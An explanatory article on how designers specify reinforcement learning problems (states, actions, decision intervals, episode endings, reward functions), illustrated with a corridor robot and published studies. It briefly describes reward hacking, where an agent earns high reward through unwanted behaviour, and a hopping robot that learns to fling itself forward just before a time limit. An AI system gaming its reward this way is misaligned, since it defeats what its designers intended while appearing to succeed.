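# How people specify reinforcement learning problems, and how far machines can design learning agents

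## What a designer decides before learning starts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program (the agent) takes an action, its surroundings (the environment) change in response, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that lead to more reward in the long run. Engineers have used reinforcement learning for Go, robot control, taxi dispatch and online advertising, and AI companies now use it to train language models. It differs from supervised learning, in which a person supplies the correct answer for each training example. A reward rates the action the agent took but doesn't show whether another action would have been better.

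Before a learning agent takes its first action, a human designer has decided what it observes, which actions it has, what earns reward and when an attempt ends. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the designer specifies the goal through a reward function, not in the agent itself, and the agent is led to the goal by maximising that function. In a maze, the designer might subtract one point for every time step, so that the shortest way out earns the most reward. It is an open question whether machines could take over these decisions, and with them the design of the agent, and answering it requires first distinguishing the decisions from one another.

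### The Markov decision process

The standard formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts, (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S is the set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself.
- A is the set of actions.
- P gives the transition probabilities: P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
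- R is the reward function: R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

Authors vary the details. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the reward depend on the next state as well, and treats the forms with and without the next state as interchangeable. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on using language models to design reward functions, adds a sixth part, ρ₀, which gives the probability of each starting state.

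*Markov Decision Processes Lecture Notes 01 Specification* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a queue at a service station. The state is the number of customers waiting, and the two actions are fast and slow service. In each time step, a new customer arrives with probability q, and the station finishes serving one with probability p, which is higher for fast service. These rules fully determine the transition probabilities P. If anyone is waiting, the queue shrinks by one with probability (1 − q)p, grows by one with probability q(1 − p), and otherwise keeps its length. An empty queue grows by one with probability q and otherwise stays empty.

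A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions: π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. "Serve fast when more than ten people are waiting, otherwise slowly" is a policy for the queue. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones weighted down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Since chance affects what happens, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, E[G]. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much. The textbook section *Reinforcement Learning Problem* also interprets this γ as a 0.1 chance at every step that the agent leaves the game. In its formulation, the agent starts with the lists of states and actions but has to discover P and R by acting. Someone who already knew P and R could calculate a good policy without any trials.

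The word "Markov" stands for an assumption, that the next state depends only on the current state and action:

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the claim that history does not matter as an assumption about how the designer represents the state, not about the world. This reading is more useful because a designer who finds that some piece of history matters can add it to the state. How much to include depends on the objective. In Van Roy's example, a vehicle chases a target along a line. The designer can record three numbers (the vehicle's position, its velocity and the target's position) or only two (the gap between vehicle and target, and the vehicle's velocity). Two are enough if the reward depends only on the gap, but not if it also depends on the vehicle's position, because a state must contain whatever the reward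 depends on. The state can sometimes leave out even things that harm the agent. In a grid game from *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, monsters appear at random and damage the agent, but the state omits them because a monster seen now carries no information about the next one. The agent's position, its damage and the location of a prize are enough, and give 250 states.

### A robot in a corridor

A smaller problem illustrates all the choices. A robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with a shelf at cell 0 and a door at cell 4. It must fetch a parcel from the shelf and bring it to the door.

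| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| States | The robot's cell (0 to 4), and whether it is carrying the parcel (yes or no) |
| Observation | The full state |
| Actions | Left, right |
| Transitions | Each move shifts the robot one cell; a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. On reaching cell 0 it picks up the parcel automatically |
| Reward | 1 for arriving at cell 4 with the parcel, 0 for every other move |
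| Discount factor | γ = 0.9 |
| Decision interval | One second, the time a move takes |
| Starting state | Cell 2, without the parcel |
| Episode ending | Delivery at the door, or 20 moves |

Five cells, each with or without the parcel, make ten combinations. The robot never stands at the shelf without the parcel, and an episode (one attempt at the task) ends when it reaches the door with the parcel, so it has to choose a move in only eight states. The best policy is to go left without the parcel and right with it, which takes two moves to the shelf and four to the door. The only reward arrives on the sixth move, so the return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A robot that wastes two moves still gets a reward of 1, but its return falls to 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The reward function doesn't depend on speed, so only the discount factor makes a faster route better. The 20-move limit strictly speaking breaks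 the Markov property, because the end of an episode then depends on a move count that the state doesn't include. This does little harm here because the best route takes only six moves.

The table lets the robot observe everything. Suppose instead that its only sensor reads the cell number. At cell 2 it should go left before visiting the shelf and right afterwards, but the reading is the same in both cases. The underlying state is still Markov, but the robot observes only part of it. This is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a POMDP as an extension of an MDP. The usual additions are a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. A good policy may then need a memory of past observations. Real applications are often partially observable. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*,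 Rawat (2026) describes a system at Meta, developed by Korenkevych and colleagues, that bids for advertisers in online auctions. The full state includes the advertiser's campaign, the auctions open to it and all the competing campaigns in them. The agent observes only a few figures about its own campaign, such as the share of the budget spent and the average past bid.

### The problem and the learner

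Specifying a problem is separate from designing a learner for it. The specification consists of the observations, the actions, the reward, the discount factor, the decision interval, the starting states and the episode endings. The transitions come mostly from the world or the simulator, though the choice of actions and interval shapes them. The learner turns experience into a policy, and its design includes the algorithm, the neural network if there is one, the learning rate, the exploration method and the amount of training. A designer could give the corridor problem to different learners without changing the table, or change the reward and keep the same learner.

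Meta's bidder shows the division between problem and learner in a working system. In the problem, one campaign is one episode, the action is a single bid every minute, and the reward is the value of the auctions the campaign wins. Rawat reports that the learner's algorithm trains on logged data and lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the logs, using two-layer networks with 512 units per layer and 600,000 training updates.

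The discount factor is hard to classify as either part of the problem specification or a training setting. Meta's value, 0.9998, appears both in the definition of the return and in the list of training settings, next to the learning rates. The discount factor belongs with the specification because changing it can change which policy is best. If γ is 0 in the corridor, all actions are equally good until the robot is carrying the parcel and is one cell from the door.

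*MLREF* formalises the split as the reward design problem, which has four elements: an environment, a set of candidate reward functions, a learning algorithm and a fitness function that scores the finished policy. The fitness function measures success separately from the reward. For the corridor, it could be the share of 100 test episodes that end in delivery. What the agent learns depends on the reward function, but also on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the starting states, which are all in the objective. A weak learner may also never find the best policy under that objective. The paper therefore overstates the role of the reward function when it claims that, as the only task-specific signal in the objective, it "entirely determines" what the agent learns.

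Academic habit helps to explain why people treat the two jobs as one. Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most researchers report results on established benchmarks with ready-made reward functions, so they work only on the learner. In a real application, how someone specifies the reward is a major factor in success or failure. Haj-Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2019) draw a similar contrast in *A View on Deep Reinforcement Learning in System Optimization*. In an Atari game, the screen is the state, the moves are the actions and the points are the reward, but a computing cluster comes with no such definitions. They trace the unstable results they found in their field mainly to poor formulation of the problem, limited observations, and rewards that are rare or nearly identical. They base this diagnosis on reading about other people's projects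 and ran no experiment that varied the formulation while keeping the learner fixed.

### People at every stage

If people do both jobs, the picture of an agent alone with its environment leaves out much of the process. Taylor (2023) builds on this point in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*. He answers the claim that reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour by arguing that the reward function must come from somewhere, and that at present it comes from a human. He considers only single agents on tasks with real consequences, which excludes Atari and board games. He divides the people involved into business staff, subject-matter experts, operations engineers, laypeople and machine learning developers, and their work into five phases.

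Identification means finding a problem worth the cost. Business staff weigh the likely return on investment, and developers judge whether the task fits an MDP. In formulation, developers write the MDP with help from subject-matter experts and a description of what the business wants. Developers mostly handle the learning phase. They choose the algorithm and network, decide whether a simulator is worth building, and divide the computing budget between tuning and training. Taylor supplements this phase with human-accelerated learning, in which all five groups can take part. For example, a pilot can demonstrate how to fly, and a layperson can at least say which of two attempts looked better.

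The decision to deploy depends on a judgement of risk, which most of the groups help make. Deployment is also the time to ask whether the MDP needs rewriting, since an agent may earn high reward by doing something nobody wanted (reward hacking). Maintenance lasts as long as the system does. Operations engineers maintain the hardware and keep it robust, developers retrain the agent when its environment changes, and someone has to revise the reward when business needs change.

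This argument combines two claims. The first, that a reward must come from somewhere, is nearly true by definition, but it leaves open who or what supplies the reward. The second, that humans supply it and do so better than any program, is an observation about the methods of 2023. Taylor allows that this could change, since algorithms may advance until an agent can go out into the world and learn tasks on its own. He also lists methods that already construct useful actions, features or extra rewards, but holds that they need significant work before they can easily help build an MDP that outperforms an expert's. He thinks full autonomy in identifying, constructing and deploying problems is unlikely in the near future. He has no experiment to support this forecast, and concedes that research questions of this kind are hard to evaluate.

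### Whether to use reinforcement learning at all

Good work later on cannot make up for choosing an unsuitable task in the identification phase. The most important criterion is that the choices are sequential, so that an action now changes what is possible later. Taxi dispatch qualifies because a driver sent across town for one passenger is in a different place when the next one calls. Where actions do not affect one another, Haj-Ali and colleagues expect simpler methods to do better, such as a bandit algorithm, which learns which of several options gives the highest reward and need not track any state. Supervised learning will usually be the better tool where someone can supply correct answers for a representative range of cases. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) puts both checks at the formulation stage, before anyone chooses an algorithm.

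An agent learns from its mistakes, so there must be enough time and money for it to make them. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) says success is more likely when the designer has a perfect model, a faithful simulator or a large amount of data. The projects that Haj-Ali and colleagues reviewed needed from about a thousand to 24 million steps. A step took milliseconds in some simulators and up to two hours in one cloud-computing project. Money can matter more than time. Meta would not let half-trained policies bid in live auctions, because slight errors could cost millions of dollars within hours. Its engineers instead added small random variations to the existing bids for two weeks. Rawat reports that even this reduced performance by about half a percent. They then trained a policy on the logs and compared versions of it in a simulator.

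Someone must also be able to tell whether the outcome is good. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, the objective is often clear and easy to evaluate in science and engineering, but usually subjective in tasks that depend on people. Even a simple objective like revenue can be hard to measure. When the online marketplace Tmall used reinforcement learning to set prices, the law barred it from showing different customers different prices at the same time, so the team could not run the usual randomised test and had to compare matched products instead.

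Last, a learned agent nearly always has an existing method to beat, and researchers have not always checked whether it does. Of the 21 entries in Haj-Ali and colleagues' table of results, six lack a comparison with the best existing method and eleven lack one with random search or a bandit. These omissions matter because simple methods can do well. In one study of compilers, random search alone improved on the baseline by 10%. Meta compared its learned bidder with its old one in two one-week tests, each over about fifty billion ad impressions, and the learned bidder did better by 0.17% and 0.16%. The gain is real, but it is small because the old bidder was already good. At Meta's volume it may well be worth the effort, but a small firm would be wise to keep its existing controller.

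Dynamic programming, another alternative to reinforcement learning, computes the best policy directly from P and R. In Rawat's simulations, it generally matches or beats reinforcement learning where it is feasible. By that standard, the corridor is not worth training an agent for, since it has only eight states and its best policy fits in one sentence. But this simplicity makes it a good example, because anyone can work out on paper how a different reward or a missing observation would affect the robot.

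## Choosing observations, actions and timing

### Where the agent ends

Before listing what an agent observes and does, a designer has to decide which parts of the system count as the agent. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives the general rule, repeated in the study notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of the environment. By this rule, a robot's motors, linkages and sensors belong to the environment, and so do an animal's muscles and skeleton. The corridor robot's wheels are also part of the environment, because the agent can always issue the command "left" but can't decide whether the wheels slip.

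The reward also lies outside the agent, even if a chip inside the robot computes it. An agent that could set its own reward at will would have no need to fetch the parcel. The agent can still know about things outside it, just as it can have a perfect map of the corridor without being able to move the walls.

The rule leaves designers some freedom, because they can put a fixed controller between the agent and the motors. If the agent sets wheel voltages, the environment begins at the motor. If the agent's command is "move one cell", the environment also includes the program that turns this command into voltages. Moving the boundary therefore changes the set of actions and usually the decision interval. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, uses simple examples to suggest that the boundary could also move during learning, as the agent gains control over its surroundings and understands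 them better. In the experiments below, people fixed the boundary in advance.

### What the agent observes

A corridor robot that observes only its cell number gets the same observations on the way out and the way back, so no fixed rule from cell to move completes the trip. The robot can complete it by turning inwards at either end and tossing a fair coin to choose its direction in the three cells between. Crossing the corridor this way takes 4² = 16 moves on average, so a round trip from the door to the shelf and back takes 32. No other weighting of the coins lowers that average. If the robot also observes one extra bit, "carrying" or "not carrying", it can make the round trip in 8 moves. From cell 2, where episodes start, the coin-tossing robot needs 28 moves on average, compared with 6 with the extra bit, and it delivers within the 20-move limit in about 43% of episodes.

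When an agent lacks an observation it needs, its success rate in training often rises above zero and then levels off well below what the task allows, while its policy stays almost random in certain situations. A larger network or a longer run won't help, because two situations that need different actions produce the same input. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) call this state aliasing in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, and explain that it causes instability as well as poor policies because the learner can't correctly assign credit to actions.

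The simplest remedy is to add the missing variable, here the output of a weight sensor. If no such sensor exists, the designer can give the agent its last few observations together, which is called stacking. In the corridor, two successive cell readings show which way the robot is travelling, so it can complete the trip by following the rule "keep going, and turn round at the ends". But the direction of travel is only a proxy for whether the robot is carrying the parcel. If someone picks the robot up halfway back and puts it down elsewhere, the new pair of readings may lead the rule to send it the wrong way. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, could in principle store the visit to the shelf for as long as necessary, but it has to learn what to store. Pardo and colleagues prefer to supply the missing information directly where possible, because this is simpler and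 makes the finished policy easier to diagnose. In a simulator, a designer can also use the hidden variable as a test. If the plateau disappears when the agent receives the variable, the incomplete observation was the cause.

A single extra input can give an agent the information it needs. In *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, Peng and van de Panne (2016) trained simulated animals to copy a reference motion, such as one cycle of a run. The reward compared the animal's pose with the reference pose at that moment, so the agent needed to know how far through the cycle it was. They supplied a full description of the current reference pose, which doubled the number of inputs. Replacing that description with one number, the phase of the cycle, gave similar results.

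Irrelevant inputs tend to slow learning, or to produce a policy that does well in training and fails when some unimportant detail changes. Suppose the corridor robot also reads a clock with twelve hours on it. Its eight decision states become 96, and a learner that stores a separate entry for each has to discover every correct move twelve times. A neural network can learn to ignore the clock, but only from data that shows the clock doesn't matter. If the parcel happened to be heavier on every training morning, the network may come to rely on the hour. Extra inputs can also bring no benefit. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) trained game-playing networks on the contents of the console's memory, 128 numbers at a time, and reports that adding the memory contents from the frames between decisions did not improve performance.

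A designer can also merge states. Two states can safely share one description if, for every action, they give the same expected reward and the same probability of moving into each merged group. States that differ only in the hour on the clock meet this condition. Cell 3 with the parcel and cell 3 without it do not, because a move right earns 1 in one case and 0 in the other. Since the two versions of cell 3 must stay separate, a move right from cell 2 leads to different groups with and without the parcel, so the two versions of cell 2 must stay separate too.

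A weaker test is to merge all states where the best move is the same. Without the parcel, the best move in cells 1 to 4 is "left". Merging these cells keeps the best policy available and does no harm in this corridor. But the merged state has only one estimated value, an average over cells that are one to four moves from the shelf. In a larger problem, a learner that compares such averages can choose the wrong action elsewhere.

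### Which actions it has

Choosing actions involves a similar compromise. Taylor describes four mistakes. A set of actions that is too large slows learning, and one that is too small rules out the best behaviour. Actions at too low a level force the agent to learn things the designer could have provided, while actions at too high a level prevent fine adjustment.

In the corridor, an agent that picks left or right at random has a 1 in 64 chance of taking the ideal six-move route. Adding two buttons that do nothing cuts the chance to 1 in 4,096. Since the only reward is at the end of the route, an agent with too many actions may go through many episodes without learning anything. Its learning curve then stays flat near the level of random play. With too few actions, the curve rises early but levels off below what people or older controllers reach easily.

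Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested changes to the action set in video games, which designers had mostly made by intuition. All the top entrants in the Doom and Minecraft competitions that the paper reviews had modified the actions. Doom has 38 buttons and five continuous controls, but the winner of one competition track used only six actions. The researchers tried removing actions, replacing continuous controls such as mouse movement with a few fixed settings, and turning separate buttons into a single list of button combinations. For each game, they compared the learning curves of agents with different action sets.

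Removing actions helped most where the action set was very large. The strategy game StarCraft II has hundreds of basic commands, and parameters such as screen coordinates can turn these into millions or even billions of choices. In a mini-game about producing soldiers, blocking currently unavailable commands was crucial for learning, and then cutting the list to the necessary commands significantly improved the final result. Neither change helped in two simpler mini-games, one about collecting shards and the other about fighting a small army. In Obstacle Tower, a platform game, agents learned more slowly whenever they could walk backwards, perhaps because random steps forwards and backwards cancel out.

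In the other games, removing too many actions could hurt performance. Agents with more movement buttons did better in the harder Doom scenarios. On Atari games, the full set of 18 actions and the smaller set of useful ones gave similar results overall, but the full set did better in the racing game Enduro, even though the extra actions had no new effects. Flattening the buttons into one list brought no clear benefit in any game, and it worked poorly in a toy navigation task as the number of buttons grew.

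Mouse control prevented learning in all but the simplest of three Doom tasks. This result on continuous controls deserves less weight than the others, because the mouse agents ran on a different software library. In the toy task, continuous control was the slowest option with one of the two libraries, but it beat some of the discrete options with the other. So part of the difficulty may come from how programmers implement continuous actions. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend starting with only the necessary actions, making continuous ones discrete, and restoring the removed actions once the agent can learn. This order also makes sense for diagnosis, because if an agent fails with five actions, the size of the action set is probably not the cause.

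The level of an action matters as well as the number of actions. Robots and simulated animals move by applying torque, or turning force, at their joints. An agent can choose the torques itself, or it can choose a target angle for each joint and leave the torque to a simple controller:

torque = kₚ × (target angle − current angle) − k_d × angular velocity

The constant kₚ acts like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and k_d damps the motion. The controller is part of the environment rather than the agent, and it keeps correcting the joint between the agent's decisions.

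Peng and van de Panne compared these two kinds of action with target velocities and simulated muscles. They used a two-legged figure with 7 links, a raptor with 19 and a dog with 21, all restricted to two dimensions. Each policy chose actions 60 times a second and trained on about six days' worth of motion. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure the share of the possible imitation reward that the trained policy earned.

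| Motion | Torques | Target angles |
|---|---|---|
| Biped, run | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Biped, walk | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Dog, rear up | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Dog, bound | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Raptor, run | 0.61 | 0.95 |

For the simple biped, the choice of action type often made little difference. Its score for walking with torques was low, but varied widely between test episodes. The gap was largest for the raptor, which also learned more than twice as fast with target angles, as measured by the area under its learning curve. Peng and van de Panne caution that other training settings could change the comparison.

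The task probably favoured target angles, because the agent was rewarded for matching poses and target angles already describe a pose. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared the two kinds of action on tasks where simulated figures had to move forwards without copying a motion. Target angles often sped up early learning but had only a limited advantage overall, so the raptor result doesn't show that they are better in general.

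Most work on four-legged robots uses target joint angles as actions, according to the review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), but the review also describes successful two-legged and four-legged policies that output torques directly. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that torque policies transfer less easily from simulation to a real robot, because a joint-angle controller with suitable constants is inherently stable. The Solo12 policy outputs small displacements from a normal standing pose, so an action of zero corresponds to standing. The joints remain springy and don't snap rigidly to their targets.

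Some actions last for several steps. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) describes an option as a policy with conditions for where it may start and where it stops. The agent selects the option once, and the option's policy then responds to what happens until it finishes. With the options "go to the shelf" and "go to the door", the corridor takes two decisions, and a random agent makes both correctly one time in four. However, the designer has supplied most of the solution by defining those options, and the agent can't turn back halfway unless the stopping condition allows it. When an option lasts k moves, the value of whatever follows must be multiplied by γᵏ. If the designer uses γ for every option regardless of length, the agent will treat a four-move trip as no slower than a one-move trip.

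### How often it decides

The discount factor applies once per decision, so how much it discounts a reward each second depends on how often the agent makes decisions. In a 60-second task with a reward at the end and γ = 0.99, an agent that makes one decision a second weights that reward at the start by 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. At ten decisions a second, the weight is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.002. A designer who speeds up the controller and changes nothing else therefore makes the agent nearly ignore the end of the task.

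The correction is to rescale the discount:

new γ = (old γ)^(new interval ÷ old interval)

For a change from one second to a tenth of a second, this gives 0.99^0.1, or about 0.999, and the final reward keeps its weight of 0.55. The same calculation explains the high value of 0.9998 for Meta's auction bidder, which acts once a minute. A reward a full day later keeps about 75% of its weight. If the bidder acted every second with the same γ, that reward would keep less than a ten-millionth of its weight. Rewards given at every step need scaling too. A penalty of one point per decision adds up to 60 points over the minute at one decision a second, and 600 points at ten decisions a second.

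Rescaling preserves the goal, but shorter intervals still make learning harder. At ten decisions a second, the learner must connect a reward with actions up to 600 decisions earlier. An agent that explores at random also stays closer to its starting point if the interval is too short, so it rarely reaches a reward. For example, a robot might move along a line at one metre a second and pick its direction at random. If it picks once a second, its typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start after a minute is nearly 8 metres. If it picks ten times a second, most of its movements cancel out and the distance is about 2.4 metres.

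In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) measured how frame skip, the number of frames for which an agent repeats its last action, affects learning in six games. The games run at 60 frames a second. They trained agents with skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180 frames, with five runs for each setting. Their learner evolved its networks over 200 generations by selection and variation, whereas most deep reinforcement learning adjusts a single network step by step.

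| Game | Best skip of the four | Score at that skip |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0 | 34 |
| Pong | 0 | 15 |
| Q*bert | 20 | 3,380 |
| Beam Rider | 60 | 1,663 |
| Space Invaders | 60 | 1,912 |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,258 |

Seaquest agents did best when they acted only once every three seconds, a skip of 180 frames. The scores for Q*bert and Space Invaders beat the best earlier results in the comparison, which were 2,165 and 1,481 respectively. In Breakout, where a player has to move a paddle to meet a ball, agents with a skip of 180 always scored zero. All these scores are a poor guide to average play, because a run's score was the highest total that any agent had reached in any single episode. But Braylan and colleagues scored every skip this way, and the size of the differences still suggests that no single interval suits all games.

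The skip also changes what the agent observes. Lasers in Space Invaders are invisible on every fourth frame, so an agent that looks only at those frames never sees them. Seaquest was less sensitive to the skip in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, which experimented with the console's memory. When the skip was raised from 8 frames to 30, the best score rose from 2,064 to 2,093 with one network and fell from 2,284 to 2,044 with a larger one.

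Why should acting less often ever help? It can't improve the best possible policy, because an agent that decides at every step is free to repeat itself. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues explain the benefit as a trade-off. They define a "price of inertia", the most an agent can lose by repeating an action once when it could have chosen again. For an agent that repeats each action d times, they prove that the best achievable value falls by at most

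price of inertia × (1 − γᵈ⁻¹) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᵈ))

Repeating actions also reduces the harm from errors in the learner's estimates. If those estimates are wrong by at most ε, acting on them lowers the return by at most 2εγᵈ/(1 − γᵈ), compared with the best policy that repeats actions d times. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 198ε for d = 1 and about 49ε for d = 4. A moderate amount of repetition is therefore likely to work best when the estimates are poor and one unwanted repeat does little harm, unlike next to a cliff, where it may do a lot.

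The corridor suits repeated moves. If the robot makes every move twice, it needs three decisions instead of six, and random choice finds the ideal route one time in eight instead of one in 64. If it makes every move three times, it bumps into the wall at the shelf and wastes one move, which lowers the return from 0.59 to 0.53. With repeated moves, the designer has to discount by γᵈ per decision and discount the rewards within each repeated action as usual.

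Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues found the same pattern in harder tasks. One is Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that an agent must swing above a given height as fast as possible. By default, the agent makes five decisions a second. After 8,000 episodes, agents that repeated each action three times did best. Lowering the discount factor from 1 to 0.99 saved about 12 steps, but keeping it at 1 and repeating each action five times saved more. Both changes shorten the agent's planning horizon, but only lowering the discount factor changes the goal, by making later rewards worth less.

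In a simulated two-against-two football game, one defender learned from a reward for preventing a goal, given only at the end of each episode. When it chose an action at every step, it became only slightly better than random play. When it repeated each action 32 times, it outperformed a defender from a team that had twice won the RoboCup robot football competition. The actions were already high-level, such as marking a player, and they make sense only if the agent keeps them up for a while.

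It is less clear whether an agent should choose its own interval. Lakshminarayanan, Sharma and Ravindran's *Dynamic Action Repetition for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lets agents choose both an action and how long to repeat it, and reports gains on the harder Atari games. In the football game, a learner that chose durations step by step did clearly worse than one with a fixed repeat of 32. A simpler method that tried a different fixed value in each episode, and favoured values that led to wins, soon settled on 31. The tasks and learners differed, so these results are compatible, but they give no reason to expect an adaptive interval to always beat a well-chosen fixed one.

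The effect of the interval also depends on the choice of action. Peng and van de Panne trained policies at 15, 30, 60 and 120 decisions a second. At the lower rates, performance dropped more for policies that set torques than for policies that set target angles. A torque stays constant until the next decision, whereas a controller given a target angle keeps correcting the joint in between. If a torque policy fails at a low rate, a shorter interval and a higher-level action, such as a target angle, are both worth trying.

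### When an episode ends

An episode can end because the robot has delivered the parcel and has no more reward to earn, or because the designer's time limit cut the attempt short. If the software reports both as "episode over", the agent can wrongly learn that there was no more reward to earn when time ran out.

The error enters through the value estimate v(s), the return a learner expects from state s onwards. After a move that earns reward r and leads to state s′, many learners adjust v(s) towards r + γv(s′). This is called bootstrapping, or improving one estimate using another. If the task has truly ended, there is no future reward to add, so the target is r alone.

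A walking robot might earn 1 point for every step it stays upright, with γ = 0.99. If it never falls, its return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If a time limit interrupts it mid-stride, the correct target for its last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but a learner that treats the interruption as a true ending uses a target of 1. The same posture then has a target near 100 in the middle of an episode and 1 at the end, so the learner learns a misleading average.

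The right remedy depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, as in a race to cover the most ground in a fixed time, Pardo and colleagues argue that the agent should observe the time remaining. If the limit is only there to restart training from fresh situations, they argue that the learner should keep adding γv(s′) when time runs out. The second remedy fits the corridor, where the 20-move limit exists to rescue a lost robot. If a courier collected the parcels after 20 moves, the robot should instead observe how many moves are left.

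Pardo and colleagues use a small grid to show that the best policy depends on what the time limit means. The grid has a goal worth 50 points in one corner and another worth 20 in the opposite corner. The agent loses a point for each move, and an episode lasts at most three steps. An ordinary learner always heads for the nearer goal, even when it can't arrive in time. An agent that also observes the remaining time stays put when it can't reach either goal in time. A learner that bootstraps at the time limit always heads for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy if time is unlimited.

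They also ran 19 standard simulated control tasks with ten random seeds each, with and without the remaining time as an input. The agents that observed the time did better on multiple tasks. With γ = 0.99, the agents without it often kept pace at first and then levelled off, which is a useful symptom to look for. An agent that walks poorly falls long before the time limit, so the missing input matters more as the agent improves and begins to run out of time. With γ = 1, the performance of agents without the time input often collapsed, because the limit then cut off a much larger part of the return.

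An agent that observes how much time is left can learn behaviour that works only because the episode is about to end. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot and a limit of 300 steps, the agent learned to fling itself forwards just before time ran out, to gain distance, and would then have fallen. This is a good strategy if only the distance covered within the limit matters. For a robot meant to keep moving it is a failure, and it would not show up in a test of the same length as training. With bootstrapping at the limit, a hopper trained only on episodes of 200 steps learned to keep going for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

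Many agents still do well despite this mistake. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons, including time limits so long that agents rarely reach them, observations that happen to reveal the time, and discount factors low enough to hide the conflict. The mistake can also be built into a benchmark. The OpenAI Gym tasks they used had a default wrapper that ended episodes at the time limit, and they had to remove it to distinguish those endings from terminations in the task itself.

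The length of the limit matters too. With a limit of five moves, the corridor robot could never deliver from cell 2, and no learner could discover that delivery earns a reward. With a very long limit, an agent that wandered into an unhelpful region could waste most of its training there. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared limits on tasks where the agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. For each limit, it counted how often an untrained policy reached the goal within 20,000 steps. The limits with higher counts also led to better final performance. A designer can make this count before training begins, which takes far less time than discovering a bad limit through a failed training run.

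The paper concludes that the learning system should tune the time limit rather than treat it as a fixed part of the problem. This holds for limits that exist only to help training, since tuning a real deadline would change the task. The effect of a limit also depends on where episodes start. A short episode can explore only the area around its starting state, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states. Peng and van de Panne started each episode at a random point of the reference motion, so that their animals experienced the middle of a stride as often as its beginning.

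Even a true ending, such as a fall, needs a definition that a program can check. Peng and van de Panne ended an episode when an animal's trunk touched the ground for an extended period, and the animal received no reward afterwards. Their torque-driven dog moved with an unnatural jitter but was surprisingly robust on bumpy ground. They suspect the jitter kept its trunk from resting on the ground long enough to count as a fall.

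## Writing the reward

After choosing the observations, actions and timing, the designer still has to specify what the agent should achieve. A reward, which is one number per step, may not be able to express every task a person might care about.

### Whether a reward can express the task

Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, conjectured that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. This reward hypothesis concerns only what a reward can express. Taylor disputes a bolder claim, that reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour.

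Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a person's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Since chance affects which history an agent gets, the person must also rank lotteries over histories. The ranking has to meet five conditions:

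- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B keeps that preference when the same chance of C dilutes both.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

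The first four are the standard axioms of rational choice, from von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they guarantee that a number u(h), the utility, can represent how good each history h is. A designer could then define each step's reward as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened, whereas the reward in an MDP depends only on the current step. Temporal indifference removes the dependence on the past. With it, the utility of a step t followed by a history h is

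u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

which is the return, built up one step at a time. The theorem also runs the other way, since any preferences that come from such a reward meet all five conditions. It does allow the discount factor to vary from step to step, so an MDP with a single fixed γ may still be unable to represent some perfectly rational goals.

Ordinary goals can break the conditions. A delivery firm might want its couriers to be as fast as possible while speeding on no more than one trip in ten. It prefers "never speed" to "always speed", because always speeding breaks the limit. Now suppose couriers follow each plan on only one trip in ten and never speed on the other nine. The first mixture still involves no speeding. The second involves speeding on one trip in ten, which is allowed and faster, so the firm now prefers it. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues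 find the same kind of reversal in constrained MDPs, where an agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit.

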